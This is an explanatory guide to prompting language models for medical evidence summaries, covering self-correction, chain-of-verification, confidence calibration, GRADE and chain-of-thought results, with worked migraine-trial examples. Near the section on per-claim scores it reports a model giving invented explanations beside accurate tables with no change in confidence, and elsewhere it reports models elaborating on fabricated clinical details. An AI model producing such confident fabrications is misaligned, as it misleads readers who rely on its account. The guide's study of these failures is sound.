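Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that asking a model to correct its own answers without new information often made them worse. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of commonsense knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

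Earlier researchers had reported gains, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This protected every answer that was already right. The importance of that protection is clear from a simple calculation. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after the review is

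$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab,$$

so the review helps only if *b* is less than *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Using the correct answers to stop revision sets *b* to zero, which nobody can do with a new summary.

Better models have fewer errors to fix, so review helps them only if it turns fewer of their right answers wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 got 66% of a set of mathematics problems right and corrected 26.8% of its errors. A DeepSeek model got 94% right and corrected 16.7%. By the formula, GPT-3.5 would benefit from review if fewer than about 14% of its right answers were turned wrong. For the DeepSeek model, the limit would be about 1%.

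Later work is more favourable to self-critique on tasks where the model can test an answer against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no right answer became wrong. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The study did not test summaries, but its results suggest asking the model to check something definite, such as whether each interval in the summary matches the trial report, rather than whether the summary is "balanced".

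Results on medical questions are less encouraging. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, let two OpenAI models review their reasoning up to ten times. On US medical licensing questions, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, it fell from 70.8% to 69.0% for GPT-4o and from 71.6% to 69.6% for GPT-4o mini. These drops are only 9 and 10 questions out of 500, so they could be noise. More tellingly, GPT-4o approved over 85% of its first answers on every test, although nearly 30% of its PubMedQA answers were wrong.

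A model may be more critical of text that doesn't appear to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed errors in their own output that they caught when the same errors came from outside. Those tests used mathematics problems, but the idea is easy to try on a summary by pasting it and the trial reports into a new conversation without saying who wrote the summary.

### Chain-of-verification

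Chain-of-verification replaces the general request for criticism with specific questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe four steps in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft.

In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate call without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to copy the draft's errors into its answers. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions, because models tend to agree with a fact included in the question.

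They tested the method on Meta's Llama 65B. In short biographies written without the method, an automated checker found 55.9% of the facts to be supported. That share rose to 60.8% when the model answered the questions with the draft in view, to 63.7% when it could not see the draft, and to 71.4% when it also explicitly compared each answer with the draft. With that last step, the biographies also got shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. By a rough calculation, unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

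In those experiments, the model answered from memory. For evidence synthesis, it should answer from the studies. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that does this, searches for more documents when an answer seems uncertain, and flags claims that it can't verify. Applied to the bad migraine summary, the questions might look like this:

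| Sentence in the summary | Question | Answer from the trial reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. A second trial also showed a clear reduction | What difference from placebo did trial B find? | 0.4 fewer days (−1.0 to 1.8) | Contradicted |
| 3. A later trial in 412 patients confirmed the benefit | How many patients were in each trial? | 240, 60 and 180 | No such trial |
| 4. Effective for people with frequent migraine | What ages did the trials include? | 18 to 50 | Too broad |

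None of these questions would reveal the missing liver events, since the questions come from the draft, which omits those events. Finding omissions requires a separate check that starts from the trial reports.

Checking can also cause omissions. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues had models extract relationships, such as a link between a gene and a disease, from 75 abstracts. A second prompt then checked each relationship against the text for negation, speculation and direction. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this removed 92.6% of the false relationships and raised precision, the share of extracted relationships that were correct, from 33.1% to 74.1%. But the reported figures imply that correct relationships also fell, from 47 to 20. If the same happened in a summary, it would have fewer errors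 but might no longer mention the liver events.

### Before or after the conclusion

Each part of a model's response can affect only what comes after it, so a list of limitations can change the conclusion only if the list comes first or the model rewrites the summary afterwards.

Putting the evidence first isn't guaranteed to help. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. One asked for the relevant evidence and then an answer, and the other asked for the answer and then an explanation. They also tested plain prompts and a form of self-critique. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

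| Model | Plain prompt | Evidence first | Conclusion first | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek | 76.9 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.4 |

Conclusion-first prompts scored 2.0 points higher with DeepSeek (about 19 questions) and 0.6 points higher with Qwen3 (about 6 questions). If each prompt had received its own random sample of 962 questions, chance alone could easily have produced gaps of up to about 3.7 points with DeepSeek and 2.1 points with Qwen3.

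Since both prompts used the same questions, a more sensitive test would count, for each prompt, the questions on which only that prompt succeeded. For DeepSeek, a split of 20 to 1 would be strong evidence of a real difference, but 60 to 41 would not, although both give a gap of 19. Liao and colleagues don't report these counts for the two orders. GPT-4o's judgments also differed from the majority view of medical students on 6 of 100 sample answers, which is another reason to treat a gap of six questions as weak evidence.

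The results make a large advantage for evidence-first prompts unlikely with these models and questions. We can infer less from them about the effect of order in evidence summaries, where a conclusion can be partly right and still omit the patients' ages. Also, the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, so it may have considered the evidence in its reasoning trace before writing its first sentence.

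Self-critique produced larger gains for some models. Each model looked for the most serious error in its answer and, if it found one, rewrote the answer using a good example from a similar case. It kept the original if the revision looked worse. After adjusting for GPT-4o's errors as a judge, Liao and colleagues report significant gains for DeepSeek (9.0 points), Llama-3.1 (2.0) and Qwen2.5 (1.2).

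The size of these gains is uncertain. The adjustment should make every gap in the table 1.25 times as large, which would give gains of about 6.3 points for DeepSeek and 4.9 for Qwen2.5. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the critique from the effects of the example and the final comparison. Still, the examples did little on their own, so the critique and rewrite probably contributed to the gains.

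For the migraine trials, a revised step 2 could ask for the studies' limitations before the conclusion, then check the finished summary in a new conversation:

Before writing a conclusion, the model should copy any limitations that the authors state, or write "none stated". It should then list other weaknesses under the heading "Inferred", giving for each the trial letter, the detail in the report that shows it, and how it should change the conclusion. In a new conversation, the model should be given the trial reports and the summary. For each sentence in the summary, it should copy the passage that supports or contradicts it, or write "not found". It should also list any main result or serious harm that the summary omits, then correct these problems and leave all other sentences unchanged.

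The last instruction is meant to reduce the risk of spoiling correct sentences. This combination still needs testing on real summaries.

### Boilerplate lists

A model can satisfy a request for limitations without saying anything useful. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that a model told to name three flaws in its output may offer three points about style. In a summary of the migraine trials, a model might write boilerplate such as "The studies had small samples and limited follow-up. The findings may not generalise, and more research is needed."

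One way to spot a generic list of limitations is to move it to a summary of unrelated studies. If every item still seems to fit, the list gives little information about the migraine trials. "Trial B had 60 patients, and its interval runs from one extra migraine day to 1.8 fewer" would be false in almost any other summary. A specific limitation can still be wrong, as GPT-5 Nano's claim about missing controls was, so it needs checking against the report.

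The other sign is that the summary's wording doesn't change, which a comparison of the final version with a draft saved before the list will show. If the list includes the limitation that no trial enrolled anyone over 50, but the conclusion still recommends the drug for "people with frequent migraine", the limitation won't affect what most readers take away.

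## Step three: assigning a confidence score

If a model ends its summary of the migraine trials with "Confidence: 85", the number could mean that the summary is probably true, that the trial reports support it, or that the trials are strong evidence. In a prompt from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), the model estimates how likely the answer is to be true, whereas in step 3 of the sample prompt it rates how strongly the trials support a conclusion. If the prompt specifies only "a confidence score", the reader has to guess which meaning applies.

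The three meanings can come apart even within one short summary:

| Claim | Is it true? | Do the trial reports support it? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces migraine days in adults aged 18 to 50 | Probably | Yes, mainly trial A | Fairly strong |
| Many patients in migraine trials improve on placebo | Yes | No, the reports don't mention it | Strong, but it comes from other studies |
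| The drug can cause serious liver damage | Unknown | Partly, since trial C reports two liver events but not their cause | Very weak |

### How reviewers grade the evidence

Reviewers usually judge the strength of a body of evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies starts lower, as *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025), a protocol for a systematic review, explains. Reviewers then lower the level if they find serious problems of these kinds:

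- Risk of bias: flaws in how the researchers ran the studies.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree with one another.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the interval is too wide to settle the question.
- Reporting bias: unfavourable results may be missing.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to divide work between AI models, used an adapted version of this list and rated confidence in all its performance comparisons as low or very low.

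For the migraine drug, assume that trials A and B were randomised, so the evidence that it reduces migraine days starts at high. Whether it stays there depends partly on how large a reduction has to be to count as a benefit. The combined estimate was 1.4 fewer days a month, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.1. If any reduction counts, the whole interval shows a benefit. If patients only care about a reduction of at least one day, the interval includes effects too small to matter, and a reviewer would probably lower the level to moderate. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists this threshold among the many things a reviewer has to specify before an AI system can rate the evidence.

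Source support and certainty of evidence can differ widely, as the liver events show. "Two of the 180 patients in trial C had serious liver events" matches its source exactly, so it should score about 99 for source support. But the certainty of evidence that the drug damages the liver would be very low, because there were only two events and trial C had no placebo group. A reader who saw only the 99 might conclude that the drug is almost certainly dangerous.

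### Two ways to measure a score

Researchers mostly test confidence scores on questions with known answers, where a score of 85 should mean an 85% chance of being right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80 to 89 and 90 to 100, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

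$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc<sub>b</sub> is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and conf<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence, written as a fraction. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

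The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 if the confidence scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

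A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and writes "70" after every answer, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. If the same model writes "95" after every right answer and "90" after every wrong one, it is badly overconfident, but a reader could find every mistake by checking the answers scored 90. AUROC therefore matters more to people who use scores to decide which summaries to check first.

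### A nursing exam

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, tested four models on 237 multiple-choice questions from China's 2024 nurse licensing exam. In one part of the study, each model explained why every option was right or wrong, chose an answer, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. As in the three-step prompt, the score came after the reasoning. Xu and colleagues counted a score of 8 or more as high confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the results were:

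| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (8 to 10) | 165 | 67 | 232 |
| Low confidence (1 to 7) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 166 | 71 | 237 |

When GPT-4o expressed high confidence, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all its answers. Someone who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would catch 4 of the 71 errors. With just these two grades, the AUROC is

$$\frac{165}{166}\cdot\frac{4}{71} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{165}{166}\cdot\frac{67}{71} + \frac{1}{166}\cdot\frac{4}{71}\right) \approx 0.53.$$

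The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) but too small to be useful. The other three models also gave high scores to at least 94% of their answers.

These were exam questions and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages don't apply to summaries by current models. The cut-off at 8 also hides any difference between answers scored 8 and those scored 10.

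### Token probabilities

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* that this hidden difference can matter. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model wrote only the letter of its answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, with no reasoning. They compared this score with the token probability, the probability the model computed for the letter it wrote.

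Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both measures.

The stated scores were mostly above 80 and in multiples of 5, but those from GPT-4o were still somewhat useful. With a cut-off of 92, a reviewer would catch about 74% of the model's errors but also check 34% of its right answers. With the best cut-off for token probability, those figures would be 87% and 21%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same questions, so both sets of figures are probably slightly better than they would be on new questions.

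Token probabilities are harder to use for a summary. An answer of "B" is a single token, whereas a summary has hundreds. A low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the sentence differently. Many chat websites don't show token probabilities. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B" in its reasoning, the final "B" will probably have a high probability whether or not it is right. Written reasoning can also make errors harder for automatic hallucination detectors to find, as a later section explains.

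### Calibration in newer models

Some newer models are better calibrated on medical questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. Each model explained its answer and then rated its certainty in response to a second prompt. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, about half of GPT-4o's 0.127. Part of each figure is noise, because with only 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely score zero. The error also varied widely by specialty, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

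Tests outside medicine show a similar spread. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). But five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

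Difficulty affects calibration too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that average confidence was 88% while only 79% of answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, which resembles step 3 fairly closely, the models rated how likely each of a set of answers prepared by someone else was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately hallucinated, and the models tended to be overconfident.

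The most recent results come from questions about supplied documents in finance, not biomedicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of 90 or more, and 21 of them were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a score of 90 or more, and 95% of those were right, compared with 69% of the 26 answers it scored lower. Checking those 26 would have caught 8 of its 13 errors. The sample is small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so the models may have been less overconfident than these figures suggest.

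Free text may be harder to score than short answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested radiology explanations written for patients by models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.124 at best), and 88.4% of the answers with the lowest accuracy rating came with high confidence.

### Whether reasoning improves the score

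The score depends on the text before it, so written reasoning could lower the score by raising doubts or increase it by supporting a wrong answer.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for an improvement. It compares six reasoning models with similar models that weren't trained to reason, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. All the models reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives and backtracking while answering. Telling a model to reason about its confidence added little, so asking it to "explain your score" may not improve the score much.

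Better-calibrated confidence scores also weren't always much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a set of trivia questions, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 model. But its AUROC, which measures that separation, was only slightly higher (0.782 against 0.769).

More reasoning does not keep improving a model's confidence scores. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning improved calibration on average, but that models became more overconfident once their accuracy had levelled off. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models estimated how confident experts were in statements about climate science, and became more overconfident with longer reasoning. This result is especially relevant to step three because the experts' ratings concern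 the state of the evidence. Longer reasoning can sometimes help a model answer a hard question, but it can't add data to three small trials.

There is little direct evidence on medical prompts. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* compared three prompts and found calibration errors of 0.279 for a direct prompt, 0.258 for self-reflection and 0.247 for chain of thought, but did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, researchers gave models worked examples of an epilepsy specialist's reasoning. A confidence measure based on the models' estimates was 21% higher with the examples than without them, but high confidence still didn't guarantee a correct answer.

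### Agreement across repeated answers

Instead of asking for a score, a user can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked each of 150 multiple-choice questions ten times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 82% of the questions it first answered correctly, but for only 26% of those it first got wrong. Its stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy. The comparison slightly disadvantages stated confidence, because the model had to rate its chance of success before answering. The model also saw its earlier answers each time, so the ten attempts were not independent.

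The nursing exam allows a fairer comparison because Xu and colleagues also asked each question without requesting an explanation. GPT-4o answered 71 questions differently under the two prompts. Based on the published counts, those questions included 47 of the 71 it got wrong on the second attempt. The table compares this with the other ways of choosing which answers to check.

| Model and questions | Answers to check | Number to check | Errors caught |
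|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nursing | Confidence below 8 | 5 of 237 | 4 of 71 |
| GPT-4o, nursing | Two attempts disagree | 71 of 237 | 47 of 71 |
| GPT-4o, psychiatry | Ten attempts not all the same | About 38 of 150 | About 14 of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, finance | Confidence below 90 | 0 of 123 | 0 of 21 |
| Fable 5, finance | Confidence below 90 | 26 of 123 | 8 of 13 |

Checking 71 nursing answers at random would catch about 21 errors. Using disagreement to choose which 71 to check catches more than twice as many, but still misses a third of the errors.

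Summaries rarely repeat word for word, so agreement has to be about meaning. One method, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by testing whether each answer implies the other. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a user asks the model ten times what trial B found. If all ten answers are "no clear difference from placebo", *H* is 0. If only six are, and the other four are "a clear reduction", *H* is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. Asking a narrow question like this works better than generating ten whole summaries, because two summaries can differ in emphasis without either being wrong.

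Measures based on agreement have had moderate results on open-ended medical questions, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 in a study cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*. Their main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. For example, a model that sees only the abstract of trial C may omit the liver events all ten times. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement and entropy to measure confidence on difficult clinical problems, and found that even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident.

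### A score for each claim

A single score for a summary of ten claims is ambiguous, because it could mean the chance that all ten are supported or the expected share that are. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and the errors are independent, the expected share is 95%, but the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

Scoring each claim separately removes this ambiguity and shows the reader which claims to check. For the bad migraine summary, useful scores would be high for the result of trial A and low for the trial of 412 patients. Sánchez goes further and argues for replacing confidence with "receipts", his term for links from each claim to a passage that someone else can check. He describes how Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, gave accurate tables alongside invented explanations, with no obvious difference in tone or confidence.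 A single score for that whole response would not have distinguished between them.

### Models that apply GRADE and related tools

Asking the model for a GRADE level gives the score a defined meaning, but the model still has to apply GRADE correctly. Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, wrote in January 2026 that no AI tool for rating evidence was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. His group is building one that must justify its key decisions so that a person can check them.

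There is more evidence on risk of bias, one of the inputs to GRADE. For randomised trials, reviewers often assess it with a structured tool, RoB 2. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that models matched the overall judgements in Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time for one version of the tool and 70% for the other. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so 100% isn't a realistic target. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reported that the model's overall agreement with people was well above some published figures for agreement between human reviewers, but clearly below the highest, at about 80%.

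Non-randomised studies seem harder to assess. Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT assess 171 of them twice with the ROBINS-I tool. They used only studies on which two human teams had agreed, so human disagreement is less likely to explain any mismatch with the models. Claude's two ratings matched each other 79.5% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the part of the tool, but matched the human ratings only 14.4% to 68.5% of the time. Getting the same answer repeatedly therefore can't replace checking it against the source. Gemini had the highest agreement with people on the overall rating, at just 40%.

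Models do better when the questions are narrow. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* tested models on a set of yes/no items for judging systematic reviews, and the best model was more than 80% accurate on every item. This suggests asking the model for the facts behind a GRADE rating, such as whether the confidence interval includes zero or whether there was a comparison group, and having a reviewer choose the level.

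### Which scale to request

For source support, three labels are more useful than a number from 0 to 100, because each label can have its own definition and lead to a specific action. The prompt should also allow the model to say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. A prompt in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) does this by including "Insufficient Data" and "Uncertain Effect" among the possible answers. For the migraine trials, step 3 might read:

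> Step 3. Label each sentence of the summary "stated" if a passage in the trial reports says it, "inferred" if it follows from the reports but no passage says it, or "not found". Copy the passages you used. Then, for each main conclusion, rate risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and reporting bias as "problem", "no problem" or "cannot tell", and give the detail in the reports that supports each rating. Do not give an overall confidence score or choose a GRADE level.

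The labels can be wrong too, so even "stated" should lead to a quick check:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Stated | Search for the copied passage, then compare the numbers, the patients and the direction of the effect |
| Inferred | Have someone who knows trial methods decide whether the inference holds, and reword or delete the sentence if it doesn't |
| Not found | Delete the sentence unless someone finds a source for it |
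| GRADE level: high | Write that the drug "reduces" migraine days |
| GRADE level: moderate | Write that it "probably reduces" them |
| GRADE level: low | Write that it "may reduce" them |
| GRADE level: very low | Write that the effect is very uncertain |

The wording for the four GRADE levels follows a common convention in systematic reviews. A reviewer should set the smallest worthwhile benefit before seeing the model's notes, and choose the level after checking them.

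Someone with several hundred summaries may still want a number to decide which to read first. The prompt should define that number, for example as "the chance, from 0 to 100, that the trial reports support every sentence in this summary". Because models' scores cluster near the top of the scale, reading from the lowest score up makes more sense than setting a cut-off such as 80 in advance. The reader should also check some of the highest-scoring summaries, because 67 of GPT-4o's 71 errors in the nursing exam were among its highest-scoring answers.

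## Choosing when to ask for step-by-step reasoning: the medical test results

In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the words "step by step" had no clear effect on how far models broadened a study's conclusion. Two larger studies from 2025 tried similar instructions on medical tasks, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, step-by-step prompting reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, while in the other it lowered the average scores of 86.3% of the models. The percentages count different things, and their closeness is a coincidence.

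### Gains on hallucination tests

The favourable result comes from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a revised version of the paper in which Kim and colleagues defined medical hallucination. They tested 11 models on seven tasks involving either medical reasoning or finding biomedical literature. The 86.4% includes only improvements that stayed significant after a correction for running many statistical tests. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

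The 86.4% is not a share of all model-task pairs, because there would be 77 of them and no whole number out of 77 rounds to 86.4%. Readers therefore can't use it to estimate how likely the prompt is to help a given model on a given task.

An earlier version of the paper describes the method in more detail. Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions from Med-HALT, short for Medical Domain Hallucination Test. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a review of AI in healthcare, explains that its creators built it from medical exams in the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan. Med-HALT has seven tests, so the seven tasks in the revised paper are probably the same ones:

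- False confidence: the prompt proposes an answer to an exam question, and the model has to judge whether it is right.
- None of the above: "none of the above" replaces the right option.
- Fake questions: the question makes no sense, and the model should notice.
- Memory (four tests): the model gets one detail of a paper, such as its title or PubMed identifier, and has to supply another.

When Med-HALT came out in 2023, the best model on its false confidence test, Meta's Llama 2 70B, was right only 42% of the time.

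Med-HALT gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 0.25 for a wrong one. If a model answers every question and gets a share *a* of them right, its average score is

$$a - 0.25\,(1-a) = 1.25a - 0.25.$$

This score depends only on accuracy, so on the exam questions "hallucination" mostly means a wrong answer, whether the model invented something or just chose the wrong drug. The memory tests are closer to a familiar problem in evidence synthesis, because a model that gives the wrong title for a PubMed identifier has in effect made up a citation. But none of the seven tests gives the model a set of studies and checks whether its summary matches them.

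Kim and colleagues conclude that written reasoning lets a model verify its own work and detect errors. That may be right, but better scores alone don't show it, because other prompts can also reduce hallucination. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, researchers gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers. A prompt that urged caution, without asking for steps, cut this to 44% on average and from 53% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the gain from "Let's think step by step" could also come from making the model more careful in general.

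The same weakness could affect a summary of the migraine trials. If someone mistakenly asks a model to "include the 412-patient trial", the model may describe that trial instead of pointing out that it isn't among the reports.

Step-by-step prompting also leaves some weaknesses in place. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes an experiment by Bedi and colleagues that resembles Med-HALT's "none of the above" test. In one question, the researchers replaced the right answer, "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". They told all six models to reason step by step, which may have limited the loss of accuracy, but every model still did worse on the altered questions.

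Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' study traced 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Saying that the drug caused the two liver events in trial C would be the same kind of mistake.

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained specifically on medical text did worse than general-purpose ones. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 51.3% for the four medical models and 76.6% for the seven general ones. This is a reason not to assume medical models are safer, but it doesn't show that medical training is harmful, since the strongest general models are probably also much larger.

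### Losses on patient records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the unfavourable result in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included classifying texts by diagnosis, extracting details, answering questions and summarising.

For each task, Wu and colleagues asked for only the answer in one prompt, adding "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". In the other, they asked the model to solve the task step by step and to "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". They scored only the final answer in both cases, using accuracy for classification and word overlap with a reference answer for questions and summaries. For many extraction tasks, the model had to find an item together with all its details, so the right drug with the wrong dose would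 not count.

Each model's overall score is the average of its scores over all the tasks, so a score of 44 does not mean that 44% of the answers were right.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 | −3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 | −4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 | −8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 | −7.6% |
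| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 | +6.3% |

Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models, about a dozen of them by less than a point. Most of the 13 models that improved also gained less than a point, and the Qwen model in the last row gained the most. The typical loss is modest, but chance can't explain losses in so many models.

The exact wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. Wu and colleagues tried four more pairs of prompts on four models, including a prompt that asked the model to reason "like a clinical expert". Each model still lost between 2.0 and 3.1 points on average across all five pairs.

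Wu and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step prompts hurt stronger models less. The strongest fifth lost 5.8% of their score on average, compared with 9.9% for the weakest fifth. But the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a low score. Their table shows that the strongest fifth lost about 2.4 points on average and the weakest about 1.7. It therefore gives little reason to expect the loss to disappear as models improve.

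### Where the written reasoning went wrong

Wu and colleagues looked for features of the reasoning trace that went with lower scores. For four models, they sorted the answers to each task into ten groups by trace length and compared each group with plain-prompt answers to the same questions. With GPT-4o, scores were roughly 5% lower than with plain prompts for the shortest traces and 15% lower for the longest. With Me-LLaMA, a medical model, the gap grew from 5% to 22%.

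Comparing answers to the same questions rules out the simplest explanation, that models write more about hard questions and get them wrong under any prompt. It doesn't prove that length causes errors. Some questions may be easy to answer directly but hard to reason through in writing, and a word limit would not necessarily fix that.

They also measured how closely the trace stuck to the patient's record. A program listed the medical concepts in the record (*C<sub>x</sub>*) and in the trace (*C<sub>r</sub>*), and they calculated two scores:

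$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|} \qquad\qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}$$

Coverage is the share of the record's concepts that appear in the trace. Overlap is the share of all concepts in either text that appear in both, so it also falls when the trace adds concepts that the record doesn't contain. Suppose the report of trial C mentions migraine, the drug, nausea, jaundice and liver injury, and a trace mentions migraine, the drug, nausea and aura. Three concepts are in both texts, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.60. The two texts contain six different concepts, so overlap is 3/6 = 0.50.

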